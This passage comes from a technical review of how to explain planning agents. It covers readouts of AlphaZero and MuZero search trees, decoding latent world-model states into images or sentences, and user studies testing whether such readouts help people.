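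Another enhancement, MAST, records a move's average result wherever it occurs, and NST does the same for short sequences, such as a move and the reply to it. In a second Breakthrough position, the chosen move averaged only 0.28 across all simulations but 0.72 as a reply to the opponent's last move. An observer can infer from this that the move answers a specific threat or opportunity, but can't tell what that threat or opportunity is.

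The generated sentences can also sound more certain than the tree warrants. In an example from Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the agent gave its chosen move a 55% chance of winning, and the text described the position as balanced. But the text also listed 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins, which would not be true of a balanced position. Many of those moves probably had only a few simulations each (one of the alternatives shown had five), the same problem as in the queen sacrifice example. Kowalski and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and did not test it with users.

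In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) let users ask their own questions. A language model, Llama 3.3, identifies which state, action or path the question concerns. A rule-based check, with a person involved in this early version, determines whether the recorded tree has enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node, a step the team calls targeted expansion. The language model then writes an answer using the visit counts, values and estimated risks.

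They tested this on FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice and may slide into a hole. For 21 handwritten questions, each paired with a recorded tree, the language model identified the right state 20 times but the right action only 15 times. The check for sufficient evidence was correct all 21 times. In 15 cases, the final answer contained all the key facts the team looked for. This measured whether the facts appeared, not whether the reasoning was sound. The study involved no users and did not separately evaluate the expansion step.

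In one sample answer, a language model with access to a recorded search tree misreported it. Asked why the agent went left, the model wrote that moving down had been rejected for its high risk of 34.1%. A few lines later, it gave the risk as 78.4% for moving down and 58.4% for moving left. If the first figure is right, the agent chose the riskier move and the stated reason is false. The answer also omitted one of the four possible actions.

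Targeted expansion suits questions such as "why not sacrifice the queen?", but it produces estimates the agent didn't have when it chose its move. AlphaZero rejected the sacrifice after ten simulations. A thousand more would show how its search evaluates the sacrifice after examining it more thoroughly, but they can't have influenced the original choice, so an explanation should keep the two sets of numbers separate.

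Qian and colleagues looked for patterns across whole games using process mining, which turns a log of events into a flowchart. For each setting, their agents played 100 games of checkers with three pieces per side. The log recorded each move together with the opponent's previous move and the reward for any capture or promotion.

One mining algorithm, the inductive miner, produced flowcharts with a perfect fitness of 1.00 in all the tabulated tests, meaning that each flowchart could replay everything in the log. Another algorithm's scores ranged from 0.10 to 1.00. A flowchart that allowed any move at any time would also have perfect fitness, and the researchers could not compute precision, the measure that would identify such a flowchart. The full flowcharts were also too complex to read, so the researchers based their explanations on a log of just ten events. Even a readable flowchart would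 mostly show the agent's habits, because the log contains the moves it played and not the visit counts of the moves it considered.

### What separates chosen lines from rejected ones

None of these tools explains the network's values. Schut and colleagues approached that problem by comparing the network's activations along the lines AlphaZero chose with those along the lines it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations in one layer at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ those at the same step of a line with a lower value or fewer visits. They looked for a vector $v$ that solves

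$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. The constraint requires the concept that $v$ stands for to be at least as present at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected one. Minimizing the sum of the absolute entries of $v$ keeps most of them at zero, so that the concept stays simple. For lines that AlphaZero chose in order to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy a single comparison, so the team added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. The method assumes that a concept explains the choice and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

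Most of the concept vectors found this way were not useful. The team looked for advanced knowledge only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then trained an earlier version of the network on example positions for each concept and checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

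They also strengthened the vector for a strategic theme, and AlphaZero's network then solved more puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence that such vectors influence the network's moves, but only for themes that people had already labelled, not for the newly discovered concepts.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and calculated lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

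| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Lines from a search tree seem to have helped very strong players predict AlphaZero's moves, but the study had no control group. When the team taught the earlier network, concept examples worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. The team made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have become used to AlphaZero's general style or received easier puzzles the second time.

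The vectors had no names, so the team inferred what one concept meant from the example positions and the grandmasters' comments. They described it as combining better placement of one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster, who studied a different concept, found AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed one afterwards.

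### A clear tree with the wrong outcome

Even a search tree that an expert understands completely may predict the wrong result. KataGo is a Go program that builds on AlphaZero's methods and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to exploit it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponents won because KataGo wrongly evaluated a large group of its own stones as safe, not because they played Go well. KataGo kept predicting a win until shortly before the opponent captured the group, when it was too late to save it.

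KataGo's search tree during such a game would have been easy to read, with real positions, a well-visited principal line and a high value at the root. A faithful readout would have shown the confident expectation of winning that the program had computed. Reading more of the tree would not have helped, because the mistake was in the values at its leaves.

The case also shows that averaging cancels errors only if some are too high and others too low. KataGo's network overrated the same group in position after position, so the mean was too high as well. More search made the program harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. An observer could not rely on a similar program to check the estimates either, because the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that were not used to train the attack.

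In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the problem, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program, mostly by exploiting variants of the same weakness.

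## What appears when MuZero's search tree is decoded into boards and screens?

MuZero's search tree stores priors, visit counts and mean values, as AlphaZero's does, so an observer can trace its principal line in the same way. But its nodes are latent vectors, so the observer needs an added decoder to see a board.

### What MuZero learns in place of the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to compute the next position, exclude illegal moves at every node, and end the search where the game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses with a learned model. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, which is the real current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after someone has won.

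The model has three networks, listed here with the added decoder. The letters follow the MuZero papers, so $h$ is a network here, not Dreamer's memory. The number in brackets is how many steps have been predicted since the last real observation.

| Network | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | $s_t = h(o_t)$ | Turns a real observation into a latent state |
| Dynamics | $r^{(k+1)}, s^{(k+1)} = g(s^{(k)}, a)$ | Predicts the reward and the next latent state |
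| Prediction | $p^{(k)}, v^{(k)} = f(s^{(k)})$ | Outputs move probabilities and a value |
| Decoder (added) | $\hat o^{(k)} = d(s^{(k)})$ | Draws a board or a screen |

In training, MuZero encodes the first observation from a stretch of recorded play, then applies the dynamics network to the next five actions in turn. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real one and the predicted policy with the search's visit counts at that point. It compares the predicted value with the result of the game or, in Atari, with the rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate. No part of the loss compares a latent state with an observation.

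Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it yields the right values for a chosen set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify, and in the limit only the true dynamics remain. With a small set, many different models qualify. Two Go positions that differ by one irrelevant stone could share a latent state, and no decoder could then tell them apart.

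### Earlier attempts to see inside

*Visualizing MuZero Models* by de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), one of the first studies of these vectors, used tasks small enough to plot. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and its position and velocity fully describe the situation. The team projected the agent's four-number latent state onto three dimensions. The encoding largely preserved the layout of positions and velocities, but stretched it so that states with similar values lay close together.

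The team then traced one successful drive through this space twice. They encoded every real observation for the first path, but only the starting point for the second, using the dynamics network to predict the rest. The two paths separated, and the predicted states ended up in a different region. A decoder trained only on encoded states would therefore have to decode predicted states unlike any in its training data.

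De Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses to reduce the separation between predicted and encoded states. One pulled predicted states towards encoded ones, and the other trained a decoder to reconstruct the real observation from the predicted state. Neither helped in CartPole, a pole-balancing task that MuZero solved about 75% of the time, but both sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rare. The separation also did less damage than one might expect, since every version still solved MountainCar when it received a real observation only at every tenth step, though each agent was tested in a single run.

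Hamrick and colleagues tested their reconstruction loss on two small pixel-based games and three simulated control tasks. The loss left MuZero's behaviour much the same, though the agent began to improve sooner in four of the five. In the control task Acrobot, the variant that searched only to compute training targets earned no reward until the team added the loss. The team measured how a decoder affects performance but did not establish what a person would see in the decoded states.

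### Five games with a decoder

To find out, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents with decoders on five games. Two were board games, Go on a 9 by 9 board and Gomoku on a 15 by 15 board. The others were the Atari games Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They minimized

$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^d\big(o_{t+k}, \hat o^{(k)}\big) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{5} l^c\big(s_{t+k}, s^{(k)}\big)$$

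where $L_\mu$ is MuZero's normal loss. The second term penalizes differences between the decoded and the real observation. The third, called state consistency, penalizes differences between the predicted latent state and the one the representation network computes when the real observation arrives.

The decoder weight $\lambda_d$ was 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, whose images are harder to reconstruct. The consistency weight $\lambda_c$ was 0 in the board games and 1 in Atari. Unlike Dreamer's decoder, MuZero's was also trained on states predicted up to five steps ahead, so training it also updated both the representation network and the dynamics network.

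For comparison, the team trained agents with the same settings but a decoder weight of zero.

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1088.74 | 1000.00 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1048.96 | 1000.00 |
| Breakout | Average score | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4528.70 | 3732.80 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.65 | 20.07 |

A lead of 89 Elo points, which means winning about 62% of the points in a match, isn't good evidence that the decoder helps. The teams of networks played only 200 games per comparison, and training adds more serious uncertainty. When Guei and colleagues varied the two weights in Go, the resulting agents ranged from 919 to 1131 Elo with no clear trend.

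The Breakout scores suggest a little more strongly that producing legible frames could slightly lower performance. With the consistency loss on, agents with decoder weights of 0, 1 and 15 scored between 382 and 385, while those with weights of 25 and 35 scored 359. Weights of 15 or less mostly gave incorrect pictures. But without the consistency loss, the highest weight gave the best score, and the team reports a single score for each setting.

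These agents were also much smaller than the original MuZero, with 18 simulations per move in Atari instead of 50 and 60,000 training steps instead of a million. Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero scored about 45,000 in Ms. Pacman, ten times as much as these agents, though the set-ups differ. A larger agent's decoded states could look better or worse.

### Boards stay clear and small objects fade

The team decoded states at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 predicted steps. Next to each decoded prediction, they showed the real observation and a picture made by encoding and then decoding that observation. Comparing the three helps to locate errors. If an object is missing only from the prediction, the dynamics network probably lost it. If it is missing from both decoded pictures, the problem existed before any prediction.

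| Game | Decoded from a real observation | Decoded after many predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones accurate | Clear over short spans, blurry by 20 steps |
| Gomoku | Mostly accurate, some blurry stones | Clear over short spans, blurry by 20 steps |
| Breakout | Outlines match, no ball | Paddle, bricks and score can blur |
| Ms. Pacman | Maze matches, moving figures unclear | Ms. Pacman, ghosts and score can blur |
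| Pong | Ball visible but blurry | Ball and score can blur |

The decoded boards and screens were more accurate in familiar situations. When the team gave a fully trained agent observations from the start of its training, while it still played badly, the decoded boards showed stones in the wrong places, and bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball were blurred or missing from the decoded screens.

They also plotted the course of whole games in a few summary dimensions. In the board games, the decoded course stayed close to the real one even when the agent predicted everything from the opening position. In Atari, it stayed close only when the agent predicted five steps ahead, as in training. The original MuZero repeats each action for four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, so five steps cover a third of a second. Such plots mostly reflect large changes in the image, so a close match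 is little evidence that a small object, such as a ball, was decoded correctly.

Even a clear board can contain an important mistake. In Go, decoder weights below 1 still gave sharp pictures, but with misplaced stones in a ko, where the rules forbid an immediate recapture because it would repeat the position. One wrong stone there can change which moves are legal.

### The missing ball in Breakout

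The decoder could not draw the Breakout ball even from an encoded real frame, although the agent averaged 359 points, which requires returning the ball many times. The encoded latent state is the search's only information about the screen, so it almost certainly carries information about where the paddle needs to be.

The missing ball is therefore not evidence that the agent had no information about it. The latent state may contain the ball's position in a form that the decoder didn't learn to draw, because a few wrong pixels add very little to the decoder's training loss. Or it may contain only less specific information, such as that moving left now leads to more reward. That would be enough to play well but not to draw the ball. The decoded frames don't show which is the case.

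Decoded frames leave even more doubt about predicted states. After ten imagined steps, the frame would look the same whether or not the dynamics network had lost track of the ball. *What model does MuZero learn?* gives some reason to suspect that it had. In 20 agents trained on Breakout, errors in predicted reward were close to zero over one step and grew steadily as predictions extended to five steps, even for the agent's own policy.

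### Reading a decoded Gomoku tree

Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku. Each node in their diagram has two boards. One shows the real position after the moves on that branch, and the other shows the image decoded from the latent state.

Along branches of legal moves, the decoded board matches the actual one. This is true of the root and four of the nodes below it, which an observer can read like AlphaZero's. Five other nodes could never occur in a game. One follows a move onto an occupied point. Another comes from continuing play after Black has won, with White completing its own row of five. The decoded boards for both are blurry.

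The team interprets the blur as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with these states. This is plausible, because recorded games contain no illegal moves and there is no correct board for the decoder to learn. However, an observer can't identify unfamiliar states from blur alone, because it also appears on legal boards after many predicted steps and, in Ms. Pacman, on moving figures in ordinary play.

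White's late row of five appeared in the pictures but did not change the value, which still indicated a win for Black, and did so even more strongly at nodes further past the end of the game. The team also tested this on 500 games by running the dynamics network for 100 steps past the end of each. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps.

Guei and colleagues found this surprising, but the original design explains at least part of it. During training, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the end of a game as a state that the game never leaves, so the network learns to repeat the final result whatever move comes next. Training covers only five predicted steps, so accuracy over ten steps goes somewhat beyond what the agents were trained on. A latent state can evidently still encode the winner when it no longer encodes the board accurately, as one would expect from an agent trained on values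 rather than boards.

Nodes past the end of the game become more common in late positions and larger searches, because the search runs out of real moves to examine. An observer who counts every node as a possible future will therefore misread these trees in particular. In a board game, the observer can avoid this by playing each branch's moves on a real board and discarding everything after an illegal move or a win.

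An observer doesn't need a decoder to see MuZero's principal line in Gomoku, because the observer knows the rules, even if the agent doesn't, and the moves alone determine the board. The decoded board is useful for checking whether the agent's model still agrees with the rules. In Atari, an observer with a copy of the game could run it forward with the same actions. A decoder is most needed where no such copy exists, as with a robot in an unfamiliar room, but the Atari results suggest that decoders work worst on detailed scenes.

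### How the agent plays well with inaccurate predictions

It is puzzling that searching through the latent states helps if they deteriorate after a few steps. Guei and colleagues offer the explanation already given for AlphaZero, that averaging cancels some of the errors.

One test compared two averages over $N$ successive positions of a game. The first averaged values computed from real observations, and the second averaged values from predicted latent states, each predicted one step further ahead than the last. In Go, the gap between the averages was much smaller for 15 or 30 positions than for a single one, probably because some predicted values were too high and others too low. In Gomoku, the gap levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which suggests that the predicted values were either all too high or all too low, though the errors stayed within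 a limited range.

The team supports this with a short argument. Suppose that simulation $t$ of action $i$ returns the true value $\mu_i$ plus an error $\delta_{i,t}$. After $n_i$ simulations, the mean is

$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

Under a known theorem about tree search, the probability of choosing a wrong action approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. The theorem still applies if $\Delta_i$ approaches zero. Based on their measurements, the team assumes that individual errors tend to grow with the number of predicted steps and that the mean error tends to shrink as the search averages more values.

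The argument depends almost entirely on its second assumption, which is close to the conclusion. It shows what follows if errors cancel, but not why they should. The measurements supporting the assumption also come from positions in real games, whereas much of a search tree consists of moves the agent would never play. The Pong result is an exception to the assumption. But a shared error need not cause bad moves. If two moves worth 0.6 and 0.5 both appear 0.2 better than they are, the agent still picks the right one. It picks the wrong one if only the weaker move is overrated by that much.

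In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He and colleagues offer another explanation, that the policy prior keeps the search away from the model's worst errors. They evaluated every possible sequence of four actions in Breakout and Lunar Lander, and of eight in CartPole. The model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They then replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and estimated the value of new nodes by random play inside the model. With these changes, search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and worked only partly in CartPole.

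The two explanations are compatible, since the prior could limit which errors enter the tree and averaging could reduce those that remain. The finding about unlikely actions is a problem for anyone reading the tree, because the rejected alternatives that help explain a choice are the branches where MuZero's model is least accurate, whereas AlphaZero's rejected branches at least contain the correct positions.

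Both explanations also suggest that a larger search could hurt performance, because it reaches further ahead and into less likely moves. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations. The Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with more simulations, the Pong agent played equally well throughout, and the Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues saw a similar drop at 625 simulations, where the median score over seven tasks was 4.7 percentage points below the normal agent's.

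When Hamrick and colleagues let the agent search with the real game instead of its learned model, its score in Ms. Pacman at 625 simulations more than doubled. This suggests the learned model was the main source of the trouble there, although searching with the real game also gave the agent information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts become dangerous again. So in a game like Ms. Pacman, a longer search may give the observer a fuller but less accurate tree.

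### Is it still the same agent?

Guei and colleagues studied agents that they had trained with a decoder so that the agents' latent states could be turned into boards and screens. They argue that the decoder did not significantly affect playing strength, but they compared the scores of agents trained with and without it, not their moves or search trees. Two agents can earn the same score with different latent states and plans, so the decoder could have changed these without affecting the scores.

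Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained one MuZero agent with a reconstruction loss and another with a decoder whose loss did not affect the agent's latent states. They then decoded both agents' states in the video games Chaser and Climber, for the current step and five steps ahead.

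The agent with the reconstruction loss kept more detail, such as the positions of characters and enemies. In Chaser, it could predict the position of the player's character over several steps, while the ordinary MuZero had precise information about the character only at the current step. An observer who studied the agent with the reconstruction loss to learn about the ordinary MuZero would therefore credit the ordinary MuZero with a forecast that it may not have.

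Part of this difference could come from the decoders. The reconstruction loss included an extra penalty for the single worst pixel, to stop the decoder from ignoring small objects, while the ordinary agent's decoder minimized only the average error. The comparison is also based on example frames from two games.

But the loss also changed how well the agent played. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels the agent had not seen before, the mean score rose from 0.50 to 0.57 out of a maximum of 1. On robot-arm tasks new to the agent, the success rate changed little, from 26.5% to 25.0% in one set and from 17.7% to 18.5% in another. Anand and colleagues suggest that in varied environments, rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the parts of the dynamics that matter for the task. If so, the ordinary agent's latent states lack useful information, and training with a decoder adds that information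 and produces a different, better player.

A team that hasn't yet deployed an agent can train it with a decoder and deploy that version, so the decoded frames come from the agent in use. If the team instead needs to understand an existing MuZero, it has to decode the latent states without changing them, and will probably see less.

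## Can a rollout be put into words, and do readouts help people?

Watching a decoded rollout takes attention, and a viewer can still miss what matters. A sentence such as "I will pick up the key and carry it to the door" would be quicker to check. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) trained a network to write such sentences from DreamerV3's latent states. They call the method Somniloquy, or sleep talking, because planning in Dreamer's latent space is known as dreaming.

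They want the sentence to include what the world model predicts as well as the agent's actions. If a household robot announces only that it will wipe the table, its owner can't tell whether it expects to find objects there or what it would do with them.

### A translator trained beside the world model

The translator is a transformer that works like a machine translation system, with latent states as the source language. One half processes a sequence of 16 latent states, the length of Dreamer's training rollouts. The other half generates the sentence one word at a time from the latent states and the words so far.

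To learn this, the translator needs latent states paired with correct sentences. Barker and Leonetti supplied the sentences by writing a rule-based narrator for each environment. The narrator reads the simulator's true state, such as the positions of the agent and the objects, and prints a description of what happened. People or a language model could write the descriptions instead. Only training requires a narrator, and the finished translator takes only latent states as input.

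The translation loss is the usual one for language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}} = -\sum_n \log p(l_n \mid l_{<n},\, s_{0:M})$$

where $l_n$ is the narrator's $n$th word, $l_{<n}$ are the words before it, and $s_{0:M}$ are the $M$ latent states. The loss is high when the translator gives the narrator's next word a low probability. Barker and Leonetti multiply it by 10, which makes it about as large as the image reconstruction loss, and add it to the world model's normal loss. The translator therefore changes the latent states during training, just as a jointly trained decoder does.

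They also trained a version in which the translation loss could not affect the latent states, and it translated about as well. The two agents earned similar rewards in one test environment, but in another, the agent whose latent states were shaped by the translation loss earned more, and more consistently. So a translator can probably be added to an existing agent without changing the agent, though a team building a new agent might prefer to train it together with the translator.

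Like Dreamer's decoder, the translator is trained on encoded states but used on predicted ones.

### How well the sentences matched what happened

Barker and Leonetti tested the translator in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and in a kitchen from AI2-THOR, a realistic home simulator. Both environments were deterministic. The agent produced a 16-step plan, the translator described it, and the agent carried out the planned actions. The narrator described what happened, and the researchers compared the two descriptions.

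They scored the match with BLEU-4, which counts shared words and shared sequences of two, three and four words, and runs from 0 to 1. Scores were high throughout training in Crafter, and lower and more variable, though still good, in AI2-THOR. Each Crafter run used a single fixed world, so the high scores don't show that the translator could describe plans in an unfamiliar world.

BLEU-4 also doesn't measure how serious an error is. Suppose the narrator writes "the agent picks up the key and carries it to the door", and the translator writes "window" instead of "door". The translation gets the delivery wrong, which is the only event that earns a reward, but still scores 0.90. If the only error were "cup" instead of "key", the score would be 0.73, mainly because a wrong word in the middle breaks up more of the word sequences the two sentences share.

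In a stochastic environment, a correct translation of a correct forecast can still differ from what happens. Barker and Leonetti built a small grid world in MiniGrid with teleporters that send the agent to a random location from a fixed set. They sampled 30 plans from each starting state, translated them all, and compared how often the sentences named each destination with the true probabilities. Their measure was the total variation distance:

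$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, \hat p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the true probability of destination $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is its share of the sentences. If a teleporter has two equally likely destinations and 18 of the 30 sentences name the first, the distance is 0.1. Barker and Leonetti conclude that the sentences capture the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". Even a perfect model and translator would have an average distance of about 0.07 in this example, because 30 samples rarely split exactly in half.

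Like a film, a single sentence can make an uncertain future look definite. When a sentence is wrong, the error may be in the world model or in the translation, and we can't tell which from these scores.

### A vocabulary fixed in advance

The translator can only use words that the narrator uses. If the narrator's rules cover the key and the door but not a vase, the translator's sentence would leave out the vase even if the world model predicted that the agent would knock it over. The test can't detect this omission, because the same narrator writes the reference description.

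This seriously limits the uses Barker and Leonetti have in mind, such as learning in advance that a robot plans to carry red wine across a new carpet, because someone would have to anticipate the danger and write a rule for it. The translator also produces a sentence when the latent state contains too little information to support one, and may then describe what usually happens. Barker and Leonetti tested only 16-step plans, so it is unclear how well the method would work on longer ones.

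Controlling the narrator's wording lets people set goals in the same words. Barker and Leonetti trained a world model on random movements in another grid world, without any rewards, and froze it. They then trained four policies inside the model, each with a goal such as "go to the red key". A policy received a reward of 1 at the first imagined step whose translation contained the goal phrase. After 100 updates, all four policies reached their goals in every test in the real environment.

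In this set-up, the sentences influence the agent's behaviour because they determine what the policy learns. A policy could in principle learn to produce latent states that the translator misdescribes as success. That evidently didn't happen here, but the environment was very simple.

### The world model's own codes

An observer could avoid the narrator's limits by reading symbols that the world model developed itself. IRIS seems a good candidate because it represents every image as a combination of codes from a learned list of 512. If one code meant "water" and another "tree", an observer could read an imagined future almost like a sentence.

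Eaton, Balloch and colleagues tested this in Crafter in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024). They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image most relevant to a chosen part of a network. For each code, they cropped the highlighted regions from many images and used a separate image-recognition network to measure how similar the crops were to one another. If a code stood for water, many of its crops should have shown water.

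Most codes were barely more consistent than randomly chosen image regions. A few corresponded to grass, water or inventory items, and one reliably matched the inventory numbers. Eaton and colleagues suggest that training doesn't push the model to assign one object to one code, because it only has to reconstruct the whole image from the codes together.

Some codes may be more consistent than they appeared, because the measurement had weaknesses. Grad-CAM highlighted nothing in 90% of cases, which the team discarded, and the image-recognition network was trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, rather than on small game graphics. But to read the codes, an observer would need to know reliably what they mean, and the study found usable meanings for only a handful.

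### Descriptions that choose a robot's action

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a much larger language model's descriptions to decide what a robot would do. In their system, FOREWARN, a policy trained on human demonstrations proposes 100 movement plans, which the system sorts into six groups. A frozen DreamerV3 world model then predicts the latent states that would follow from each plan over 64 steps, or about four seconds.

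An 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 then describes each prediction, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. The model normally accepts images, but the team replaced its image input with 16 of the predicted latent states and fine-tuned it on descriptions they wrote by hand. Afterward, the same model reads all six descriptions together with the user's instruction and picks a plan.

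The researchers judged for themselves whether each description matched what the robot really did when picking up a cup or a bag of chips.

| What the language model received | Language model | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Latent states from real future images | Fine-tuned Llama | 85% |
| Predicted latent states | Fine-tuned Llama | 82% |
| Current images and planned actions as text | Fine-tuned Llama | 37% |
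| Real future images | GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 52% |
| Frames decoded from predicted latent states | GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 35% |

The world model clearly helped. Without its predictions, the same language model with similar fine-tuning was right less than half as often. It is less clear that reading latent states works better than reading decoded frames, because that comparison also changes the language model and the training. GPT-4o was right only about half the time even with real images, so much of its difficulty was unrelated to the decoder.

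Wu and colleagues also provide evidence against scoring descriptions by their wording. They compared descriptions of three outcomes: grasping the cup by the handle, grasping it by the rim, and failing to grasp it. ROUGE-L, another measure of shared word sequences, could not cleanly distinguish pairs of descriptions with the same outcome from pairs with different outcomes. GPT-4o worked much better as a judge. This adds to the doubt about relying on BLEU-4 for Somniloquy.

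The team then gave the robot 20 attempts at each task and measured how often it completed the task the way the user wanted. The third task was to put a fork in a bowl. The team also changed the instructions, for example by telling the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so it should grasp the rim instead.

| How the system chose a plan | Original instruction (cup, bag, fork) | New instruction (cup, bag, fork) |
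|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| Descriptions of predicted latent states | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |
| Language model choosing directly from latent states | 80%, 40%, 50% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| Classifier predicting success from latent states | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| Descriptions without a world model | 40%, 20%, 20% | 30%, 50%, 20% |

With the original instructions, a classifier that used no words did as well as FOREWARN. The descriptions became useful when the instructions changed. The classifier was bound to fail then, because it had learned what counted as success under the old instructions and didn't receive the new ones. The language model that chose directly from latent states is a fairer comparison, because it received the new instructions. It still did much worse without the intermediate descriptions.

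Like DREAMSTEER's frames, these descriptions are part of the reason for the action. They explain the choice among the six plans but not why the original policy proposed those six.

Even so, a good choice doesn't prove that the description behind it was accurate. In a related test, the system judged in advance whether a plan would succeed. The version without a world model described the robot's behaviour correctly only 35% of the time, but its verdict was right 63% of the time under the original instructions. Because there were only two possible verdicts, a wrong description could easily lead to the right verdict.

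A language model can also choose badly when the descriptions are accurate. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) note in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that language models are often overconfident even with perfect descriptions. If all the plans would fail, the model may still pick one. Their follow-up system, in which Gemini describes the decoded frames, adds the option "none of the above" and uses labelled examples to calibrate the model's confidence. If several plans remain plausible, the robot asks the user what they meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks for help with the movement itself.

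Another approach is to let the observer supply the sentence. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a world model whose predictions can be compared with text, because a frozen network maps both into a shared space and measures their similarity. Training the world model requires no descriptions, so the observer isn't limited to a narrator's vocabulary. The system uses this similarity to find actions that match an instruction. An observer could presumably also use it to check how closely an imagined future matches "the robot knocks over the vase", but this would help only with outcomes the observer thought to check.

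### Showing people the scene the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readouts in the form of pictures help people understand an agent, which none of the experiments above did. The method is for users who want to know why an agent didn't do what they expected, and who can't retrain it but may be able to change its surroundings.

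Singh and colleagues trained a second world model alongside DreamerV3's own to work backwards:

$$\text{forward: } \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reverse: } \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The reverse world model learned from the same recordings, played in reverse order. The explanation takes four steps:

1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
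3. The reverse model infers what state would have come before it.
4. A decoder turns the inferred state into a picture.

Suppose someone has moved the key from its usual place by the wall, and the agent wanders around instead of picking it up. Ideally, the method would produce a picture of the agent by the wall with the key in front of it. A user who compares this picture with the real room can see that the key is missing from its usual place.

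In the experiment, 70 people recruited online watched videos of a robot trying to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed something in the environment, and participants had to work out what.

All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. One snapshot showed the moment the robot first departed from the best course of action, and the other three came from random moments. The 37 people in the treatment group, but not the 33 in the control group, also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the agent would have expected to see if it took the right action. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

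| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The difference was large and statistically significant in every scenario. Participants gave 96 correct answers out of 148 with pictures, and 35 out of 132 without. The pictures helped least when a non-essential object was missing. In that case, 27 of the 37 people who saw them still answered incorrectly.

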